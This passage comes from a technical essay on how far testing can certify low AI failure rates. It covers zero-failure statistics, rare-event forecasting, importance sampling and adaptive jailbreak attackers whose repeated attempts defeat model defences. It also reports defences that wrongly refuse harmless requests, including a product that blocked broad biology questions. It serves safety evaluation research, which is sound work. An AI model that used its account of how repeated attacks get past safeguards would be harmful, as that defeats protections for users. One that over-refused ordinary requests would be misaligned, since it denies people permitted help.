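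The ten missed failures are much harder to find, because they are among the 98,911 outputs that the grader passed. An auditor who reads 1,000 of those at random will most likely find none. By the zero-failure rule, that only shows that failures make up less than 0.3% of the passed outputs, and 0.3% is three times the rate that the exercise was meant to measure. An auditor could instead test the grader on failures that people have collected or deliberately provoked. This needs far fewer labels, but it gives the right sensitivity only if the grader catches those failures at the same rate as the ones that occur in use.

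## How rare a failure testing can rule out

The sixth premise behind a perception target is that the required failure rate is high enough to confirm with a feasible number of tests. With enough effort, a tester could confirm Pai's objective of fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000. Engineers of cars and critical software have known for decades that it isn't practical to confirm much stricter targets by testing.

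### Miles and hours without a failure

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, cars that never killed anyone would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars do sometimes kill people, estimating a rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years with the same fleet.

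Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough, and the fleet would cover that distance in about nine weeks. Test driving before release can therefore show whether the cars injure people too often, but deaths are too rare to test this way.

Critical software has even stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. The number is not absurd, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The difficulty is in demonstrating it. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no opinion about its reliability beforehand, then

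P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. An even chance of a billion more hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

An observer who already trusts the program needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that trust. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests a program for a thousand hours without failure, and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a million, must essentially have believed this before testing. They found each kind of evidence they considered too weak to justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of its *n* projects, for instance, the expected probability that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 92% after ten projects. Mathematical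 proofs apply to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a safety engineers' mailing list, makes a related objection to Kalra and Paddock. Nobody builds a car without taking precautions, so the realistic question is how much the test miles add to the confidence engineers already had. This framing is better, but it helps language models less than cars, because language model developers understand much less about why their product works.

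Littlewood and Strigini never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges each output now mattered more. Testers of language models can likewise run a million prompts easily, but they must then trust a grader's verdicts on the replies.

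### Twelve thousand failures a week

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each has one conversation a week, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations means 12,000 failures a week. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that behaviour too unlikely to appear in testing will still appear regularly in public use.

Developers cannot run enough tests to match this scale. To show that a product fails less than once a week on average, the zero-failure rule requires about as many tests, all without a failure, as the product has conversations in three weeks. For this product, that is 3.6 billion tests.

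A smaller test gives little reassurance about the near future. Suppose a model completes 300,000 representative conversations without a failure, enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no prior opinion about that rate should expect an even chance of a failure within the next 300,000 conversations, which OpenAI's users would get through in two and a half minutes.

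### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test without failures should change somebody's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: the model's rate of harmful replies is either *p* or half of that. A clean result is possible under both, so its value depends on how much less likely it is under the worse one. This comparison is the likelihood ratio:

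likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

where *n* is the number of independent prompts. Multiplying the odds of the worse hypothesis before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 138, the ratio is 0.5, so 138 clean replies halve the odds that the model is at 1% and not at 0.5%. Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458.

The 299 tests required by the zero-failure rule fall between these numbers, but the rule doesn't compare two failure rates. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 299 tests 5% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% rate would pass them all only 22% of the time, so a pass is unlikely at either rate. A pass therefore reduces the odds of the 1% rate relative to the 0.5% rate by a factor of about 4.5, much less than one might expect from the 5% figure.

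The required numbers grow tenfold when the failure rate is ten times lower. The last row shows how many failures each rate would produce per week across 1.2 billion weekly conversations.

| Clean prompts needed | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To halve the odds of the worse rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| So that a model at this rate passes at most 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
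| To reduce the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| To reduce the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Failures a week at this rate | 12 million | 1.2 million | 120,000 | 12,000 |

The row a tester needs depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one. If it is *L* times as bad, the tester should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*. A regulator who starts from even odds and sets *L* at 100 needs the row for a hundredfold reduction in those odds.

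Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. With that budget, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur states this as an impossibility theorem, but the limit depends on the assumed budget. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, and a million independent prompts would lower the boundary to 1.4 in a million. That rate would still allow about 1,700 failures a week among 1.2 billion conversations, so a larger budget would not solve the problem.

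By the same formula, in a test of 520 prompts, a clean result and a single harmful reply are equally informative at a failure rate of about 1.3 in 1,000. Below that rate, the harmful reply is more informative. At 1 in 10,000, a clean result lowers the odds of the worse hypothesis by less than 3%, while a single harmful reply nearly doubles them.

Above that crossing point, a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful reply. At a rate of 1%, Kaur's example, it carries 1.4 times as much information. A model at 1% would give about five harmful replies to 520 prompts and a model at 0.5% would give between two and three, so a single harmful reply is also evidence for the lower rate.

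### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight widely used sets of safety prompts, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would complete AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure 59% of the time.

Comparing two models is harder. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a failure rate of 0.5% and one of 1%. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting that difference ranges from 15% to 59%. A developer who claims that a new model halves the rate of harmful replies may be right, but usually cannot show it with one of these suites.

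The audit compares the suites only by size. Kaur took the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the harm rates. One suite measures whether models refuse harmless questions, and another consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither would produce an ordinary rate of harmful replies, however many prompts it contained.

Test sets also provide less evidence than their sizes suggest, because authors often write many prompts from one template and a model tends to treat those prompts alike. If *m* prompts share a template and their results have a correlation of ρ, each prompt counts as roughly 1/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] of an independent one. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a 1% failure rate.

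Kaur gives an example of how published results obscure this. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but the company sampled five replies to each prompt. If a prompt counted when at least one of its replies was harmful, the rate per reply could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. A ceiling should limit the rate per reply, because replies are what users receive, but that rate can't be calculated from the card.

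### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Testers can also learn more from several replies to the same prompt than from a single pass or fail. A prompt that produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts will probably pass an ordinary test, but it is much closer to failing than one that does so once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a harmful reply for each prompt in a small test, then use the highest values to forecast the probability for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

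Their method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Each prompt has a probability *p* of eliciting the behaviour, and its score is −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is nearly a linear function of that score once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to higher scores.

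In practice, −log *p* shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a 1 in 10,000 probability of failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 probability. In base 10, −log *p* falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 2.25 and 1.69, which correspond to forecast probabilities of about 0.6% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

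Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including tests with as few as 100 requests, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ones.

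Over all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten. Since 72% of them were off by less than one power, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers on average, a factor of more than 3,000. A developer therefore cannot treat the method's output as a bound, although probabilities this small are hard to forecast and a wrong forecast of a tiny risk may not matter much.

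Another of their forecasts, more relevant to a ceiling, estimates the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold when no prompt in the test exceeded it. Its average error was a factor of six or seven. A developer who wanted to stay below 1 in 100,000 could aim for a forecast of 1 in a million, which would often, though not always, leave enough margin.

Most of these experiments measure the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which researchers can read from the model's output probabilities, but real instructions can take many forms. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts.

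The forecasts also assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution and that nobody adjusts their prompts to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to 1.2 billion conversations is an increase of more than a millionfold. They expect the line to continue, but a small test cannot check the shape of the tail beyond its data.

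### Making rare replies common

Measuring each prompt's probability of failure by brute force takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show why one reply per prompt is not enough. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open-weight models, first taking each model's most likely reply to each request and then sampling 10,000 random replies.

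| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many replies, even a very accurate grader can produce misleading results. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The Olmo result reduces this concern, because it implies that the grader wrongly flagged at most about two in 100,000 of that model's replies. Such errors could explain most of the 74% only if the grader were far less accurate on Llama's replies.

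To avoid sampling 10,000 replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse. They sample replies from the unsafe version, and then correct for having done so:

estimated risk = (1/*k*) · Σ *h*(*x*) · *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), over *k* sampled replies *x*

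Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives this reply, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the unsafe version does. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful replies 20% of the time and is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give each of them. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version will include about 100 harmful replies, each counting as 1/2,000, so the estimate is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful replies.

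Angell and colleagues report that this method matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the unsafe version hardly ever produces, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples won't show the error. Some of the published estimates are also far too small for brute force to confirm. The estimate for one request to Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, but the brute-force comparison used 10,000 replies.

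A precise risk estimate for one prompt is little help in predicting the risk for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's risk from about 1 in a million to 19%. A ceiling on risk must therefore apply to a distribution of wordings. Angell and colleagues did predict the highest risks in one part of the reworded requests from another part, but they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request will have appeared in both parts. Predicting the highest risks among new requests would be a harder test.

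The method needs the model's weights, so a developer can use it but most outside testers cannot. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. Related techniques are at a similar stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches a model's internal activity for rare events, which is easier than searching text because the activity varies continuously.

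### Bounds without sampling

All of these estimates depend on which replies are sampled. *BEAVER* describes a program that avoids this by searching systematically through a model's possible replies to one prompt. The program repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished reply and computes the probability of every token that could come next. When a reply is complete, a fixed rule marks it as acceptable or a violation. If acceptable replies add up to 60% of the probability and violations to 12%, the remaining 28% is unresolved, and the true probability of a violation is between 12% and 40%. These bounds are certain for the given rule, so they need no confidence level.

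The search is good at showing that a prompt is dangerous. In tests of whether five open-weight models continue a text with toxic language, it identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts (those with a violation probability above 10%) as a sampling method with the same budget, while running the models less than a quarter as often.

The search is much less suited to showing that a failure is rare. On the same task, the average gap between the bounds ranged from 21 to 39 percentage points across models, even though no reply was longer than 32 tokens. Certifying a failure rate below 0.1% would require resolving at least 99.9% of the probability, but these experiments set aside up to 1% at every token. An ordinary chatbot answer is longer and has many more possible continuations, so the search would leave even more of the probability unresolved.

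### Which harms a rate can govern

A failure rate works as a requirement when people can tolerate individual failures and the permitted rate is high enough to measure, as with invented facts. GPT-5.4 produced them in about 322 of every 100,000 replies, and a random sample of 100,000 would measure that rate to within about 35, not counting the grader's errors. Extremist content, at about 5 per 100,000, is near the limit of what such a sample can measure, because five cases are compatible with a true rate from 1.6 to 11.7 per 100,000.

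The volume of use matters as much as the harm. A clinic that has 50,000 conversations a year and accepts one serious failure every two years needs a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100,000. Its supplier can support that with 300,000 tests without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible. For the same failure to be as infrequent in a product with 1.2 billion conversations a week, the rate would have to be about a million times lower, and no test before release could show that.

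For some harms, such as usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, one failure may be too many. One reproducible reply is enough to show that a model can give such instructions, but a test without failures cannot rule it out. Extrapolation and importance sampling are worth using because they can indicate that the risk is higher than it looks, but a low estimate from either depends on assumptions that the test does not check.

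Better evidence requires procedures that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply than a list of prompts does. Kaur gives the example of a team of expert attackers who would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, as much as after about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. Telling these cases apart requires knowing both success rates. Developers can measure the rate for unsafe models by running the campaign against a model known to be dangerous, though Kaur finds that almost none report the result. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, because the models tested must really be acceptable.

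Developers can also stop relying on the model alone. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms as well. A chatbot could similarly have a separate filter that blocks dangerous replies. If the model and the filter each failed once in 10,000 times, independently of each other, both would fail together once in 100 million times. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately built programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past the filter too. The combination therefore has to be tested, and direct testing has the same limit on how rare a failure it can rule out.

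For harms below the boundary, Kaur recommends that developers state that no feasible number of clean test results can certify the model, and name the other evidence they rely on. A buyer or regulator can examine that evidence, which is more useful than a report that 520 prompts produced no harmful replies.

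## Failure rates when users search for failures

The fifth premise behind a perception target is that inputs are not chosen to expose the system's weaknesses. This holds for pedestrians, since hardly anyone decides how to cross a road by studying which people a detector missed. But when a language model refuses a request, some users reword it and try again until they get what they want. These adaptive users choose each input based on earlier outputs, so the model's behaviour influences which inputs it receives.

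### What the average no longer bounds

A ceiling of *p* on the average failure rate allows a chatbot to fail on every request in a language that makes up less than *p* of its traffic. It also allows the chatbot to always fail on a single input *x* if the input's probability *D*(*x*) is below *p*, and almost every specific text is that rare. If a model always fails on a prompt that ordinary users type once in a billion requests, the prompt adds one billionth to the failure rate, but a user who finds it can make the model fail at will.

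An adaptive user follows a strategy σ, a rule that picks the next input from all the inputs and outputs so far. The inputs then come from a distribution that depends on both σ and the model *f*, and the fixed *D* in the requirement no longer describes them. What matters is the best that such a user can do within a budget of *k* attempts:

*R*ₖ = max P(at least one failure in *k* attempts), over all strategies σ in a set *S*

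The set *S* must exclude strategies that depend on knowing where this particular model fails. If *S* contained every possible strategy, it would include "start with the worst prompt", and *R*₁ would already be the worst case. A budget is only meaningful for people who have to search because they don't know the failures in advance.

Testers can estimate an average failure rate from a random sample, and the estimate is as likely to be a little too high as a little too low. When they estimate the maximum failure rate that users could cause, each strategy they try gives only a lower bound, because someone else may have a strategy that causes more failures.

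Adaptive users also add little to the average failure rate. If they account for a share *a* of conversations and cause a failure in a share *R* of those, they add *a* · *R* to the overall rate. If they have one conversation in 10,000 and *R* is 63%, they add 6.3 failures per 100,000 conversations. A ceiling of 0.1% allows 100, so the model could pass even if these users caused a failure every time.

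### A thousand attempts

In the simplest case, a user repeats the same kind of attempt and each one succeeds independently with probability *p*. Then

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 0.1%, the user's chance of finding at least one failure is 1% after ten attempts, 9.5% after 100, 50% after 693 and 63% after 1,000.

For a ceiling of 0.1%, the zero-failure rule requires 2,995 clean tests. A user who makes that many attempts on a model with exactly that failure rate has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. In general, *n* clean tests are compatible with a failure rate at which *n* attempts would almost certainly produce a failure. A clean test therefore gives a developer little reassurance if a determined user can make at least as many attempts as the test included.

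Real success rates usually rise more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for strong attacks on an older Anthropic model. The attackers are third parties, not users, but the same arithmetic applies.

| Attempts | Measured success | If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
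| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap arises because some targets are much harder than others. An average of 0.1% could mean that every harmful request has a 0.1% chance of success, or that one request in 1,000 always succeeds and the rest never do. After 1,000 attempts at each request, 63% of requests will have succeeded at least once in the first case, but only 0.1% in the second. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out, for repeated attempts at reasoning questions, that putting the average chance into the formula can overstate average success when the chances vary. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions.

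Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports nearly equal attack success rates per attempt in two kinds of task, but the share of scenarios with at least one success differed widely. An automated attacker, again acting as a third party, made 200 attempts in each scenario. In coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios (about a third). In tasks where the model operated a computer's graphical interface, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, but all of these successes, about 15, were in one of 14 scenarios (7%). If each attempt had independently had a 0.56% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about two thirds of scenarios.

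The two measures can move in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5, an extra safeguard in coding lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11. That may be due to chance, but a requirement has to specify which measure it limits.

### A model of uneven difficulty

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own chance of success per attempt. They assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is approximately

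share still resisting ≈ *C* · *N*^(−α), where *C* = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and *C* does not depend on *N*. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the resisting share by 10^(−α). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, that factor is about 0.4. The table compares this distribution with a constant chance equal to its mean.

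| Attempts per request | Constant chance of 9.1% | Beta distribution with mean 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% |

A smaller α means that more requests have a single-attempt chance of success close to zero, so average success rises more slowly in the long run. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one sentence, but this relationship follows from their formulas.) *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves more generally that average success follows a power law of this type if and only if the distribution of single-attempt chances behaves like a power law near zero. The hardest requests therefore determine how average success rises in the long run, and a short test provides the least information about those requests.

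Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to forecast success within 1,000 attempts, for 12 combinations of attack method, target model and grader. Their forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a naive method that takes each request's observed success rate as its true one. The naive method assigns no chance of success to a request that failed all 100 attempts. But a request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt will fail 100 times in a row about 61% of the time, and 1,000 times in a row less than 1% of the time.

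The forecasts are less impressive as estimates of the share of requests a model still resists. In eight of the 12 combinations, more than 92% of requests had succeeded by the thousandth attempt, so a high forecast could not be far off. The worst forecast was 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%, which put the share of resisted requests at 17.5% instead of 11.4%. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for a model that rarely fails, which is the main case for a safety requirement. Jones and colleagues forecast from the riskiest prompts, which addresses that case more directly but with much larger errors.

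The results show that one attempt is a poor basis for ranking methods. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt, overtook it by the fifteenth and led by 93% to 75% after 1,000. Feng and colleagues can also estimate how many attempts it takes to succeed on 95% of requests. In three examples based on 200 attempts per request, they forecast 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

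*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) found that mixtures of Beta distributions also work well on ordinary benchmarks in mathematics and science. With five attempts per question, the mixtures forecast results for 60 attempts with an average error of 1.4 to 6.6 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 12.9 to 14.8 for the naive method. The paper recommends direct measurement once the number of trials reaches the target.

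Both models assume that attempts at the same request are independent, so they describe a user who keeps trying but learns nothing from earlier attempts. Feng and colleagues also stress that the fitted parameters apply only to one collection of requests and one combination of attacker, target and grader.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured how much persistence and learning each contribute to an attacker's success. It compared a fixed list of prompts, each used once, with an attacking model that could make up to ten attempts at each harmful behaviour and revise them as it went. The paper's defence adds safety instructions to every request and has the model check its reply before release. The table gives the number of successful attacks on 100 behaviours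 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

| Test | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 33 | 11 |
| Up to ten attempts, replies hidden from the attacker | 70 | 41 |
| Up to ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Most of the increase came from repeated attempts. Letting the attacker read the replies added two successes without the defence and seven with it, and neither difference is statistically significant. With only 100 behaviours, the study could easily miss a real benefit of several percentage points. The attacker was also a small model, and a more capable one might learn more from the replies.

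The defence still helped, preventing 22 successes in the fixed test and 24 in the adaptive one. But the fixed test understated the remaining risk, with 11 successes compared with 48 in the adaptive test.

Fixed tests can also fail to show which defence is better. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, two simpler defences let through 8.0% and 7.0% of 300 fixed prompts, too close to tell apart. Against the adaptive attacker, the rates were 16.3% and 31.3%, so a developer who had picked the defence with the lower fixed score would have chosen the one that failed almost twice as often.

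Collecting successful attacks and using them as the next fixed test doesn't help much, because which attacks succeed depends on the model. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model and replayed each one once against Llama with the same defence. Only 7% worked. A list compiled from one model therefore makes another look safer than it is.

The models in this study are small and its defences are lightweight, but the pattern is more general. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks tailored to 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Anthropic likewise warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its own adaptive tests overstate the danger in some respects, because the attacker practises on the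 test scenarios and gets many attempts. Real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection if they keep trying.

### How car makers divide the problem

Automotive engineers deal with deliberate attacks separately from ordinary failures. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers foreseeable misuse but excludes attacks and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. Borg and colleagues therefore do not discuss security in their safety case for SMIRK.

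Attacks fall under a different standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021) describes as a framework for managing cybersecurity risk. Under this standard, engineers rate an attack's feasibility from very low to high instead of estimating how often it will happen. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the software company itemis, explains that this is because "attackers don't roll dice" and instead choose the path that takes the least effort.

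*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes a points system for the effort an attack takes, from EVITA, a vehicle security research project. It adds up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment. An attack that takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4), with restricted information (3), up to a day's access to the car (1) and specialised equipment (4), scores 18, which counts as moderate. If someone then publishes a tool that lets anybody carry out the same attack in an afternoon, the score can fall to 1.

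When several paths lead to the same harm, the easiest one determines the rating. A car with 99 very difficult paths and one easy path therefore gets the easy path's rating. Like *R*ₖ, the rating is a maximum over strategies. An average over the hundred paths would hide the easy one.

Separating misuse from attack works for cars because the two mostly involve different people and different parts of the vehicle. A driver who stops watching the road is misusing the car, and someone who tampers with its communications is attacking it. A chatbot receives ordinary questions and deliberate attacks through the same text box. Someone who rewords a refused question once may just have been misunderstood, while someone who does so 500 times is probably attacking, but there is no clear point where one becomes the other. A developer can't exclude feature abuse either, since many of the most serious harms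 begin with a user who wants the harmful answer.

### Three alternatives to an average

A developer who wants to limit what adaptive users obtain can write the requirement in three ways.

| Requirement | What it demands | What testing can show |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | No input in the set ever leads to a failure | A violation, but compliance only if testers can check or prove every case |
| Ceiling within a budget | No listed strategy succeeds more than a share *q* of the time within *k* attempts | A violation, or compliance for the strategies tried |
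| Minimum cost | Every listed strategy costs at least *c* before it succeeds half the time | A violation, or compliance for the strategies tried |

The worst-case demand is the strongest and the least realistic for open-ended text. Even the most resistant model that Angell and colleagues tested gave at least one harmful reply to 18% of the requests within 10,000 attempts per request. A worst-case demand is more useful for a narrow rule, such as that a program never sends a payment above a fixed amount, because ordinary code outside the model can enforce that rule.

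A maximum success rate for attackers within a set number of attempts is easier to test. On a benchmark of 1,130 attacks on agents, Anthropic reports that an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the figures were 0.2% and 0.5%. Only Claude Opus 5 would meet a limit of 5% within 15 attempts. However, these attacks come from a fixed collection, so the extra attempts only repeat them. For an adaptive test, the requirement must also specify who or what will attack and how much they may know about the system.

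Larger budgets soon require a lot of testing. Showing with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 1% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts takes 299 unsuccessful campaigns of 1,000 attempts each, or 299,000 attempts in total. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, meeting this target requires the model to fail on no more than about one in 100,000 attempts.

The requirement also has to specify whose attempts it limits. A company can suspend an account after 20 suspicious attempts, but a person with 50 accounts still gets 1,000. People can also share what they find, so 1,000 users making one attempt each may together learn as much as one user making 1,000.

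The number of attempts is a crude measure of effort because some attempts take far more work than others. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* tentatively proposed treating a security breach like a system failure, with a rate of occurrence. Later work, including *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, discusses using the attacker's effort as the variable. This effort is hard to measure because it includes education, skill and experience.

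Ehghaghi and colleagues measure only computation. They borrow the work factor from classical security, where it means the computing effort needed to break a system. For each attack, they plot the success rate against the average number of arithmetic operations used so far, including those of the target, the grader and any attacking model. They use this plot to find the number of operations needed to reach 50% success.

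In one example, two models are asked for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, but both count as a 100% success rate within ten attempts. The ranking of attacks can also change when they are compared by computation instead of success rate. Against a version of Qwen2.5-7B, one method succeeded within ten steps 97% of the time and another 94%, but the first needed 39 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate and the second only 23 trillion. A third method needed about 400 trillion.

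Since attackers can choose the method that needs the least computation, any required minimum has to apply to that method. In another comparison, extra safety training raised the smallest of three amounts of computation only from 21 to 25 trillion operations. These amounts would deter nobody. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that running an attack on 200 requests took between half an hour and ten hours on one graphics processor, or 9 seconds to 3 minutes per request.

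Computation is a good unit for comparing laboratory attacks but a poor one for a contract, because it leaves out the skill, time and risk of getting caught that car makers' ratings at least partly cover. It also reflects only the effort of finding the first working prompt. If someone publishes that prompt, others can reuse it with almost no effort, so a required minimum amount of computation needs regular reassessment and a plan for responding to published attacks.

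### Why averages still matter

Most users are not looking for failures. Someone who asks about a tax form needs a low rate of invented facts, and a target for the average rate over ordinary requests limits this. Attack tests provide very little information about that rate.

Strict limits on attackers' success can also make a model less useful to everyone else, because a developer can meet them by making the model refuse more. Bayoumi and colleagues tested this with 250 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. Their defence raised the share of wrongly refused requests from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary requests would produce much lower rates. Stronger defences also brought clearly diminishing returns. On Qwen, the simplest defence lowered the adaptive attacker's success by 11.7 percentage points for each additional point of wrong refusals, and the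 strongest by only 2.9.

Commercial products involve the same trade-off. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complained that Claude Fable 5 handed a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its successor, Fable 5.1, because the new model was more capable in cybersecurity. Anthropic expected fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but accepted that its filters would "continue to block some benign or borderline uses".

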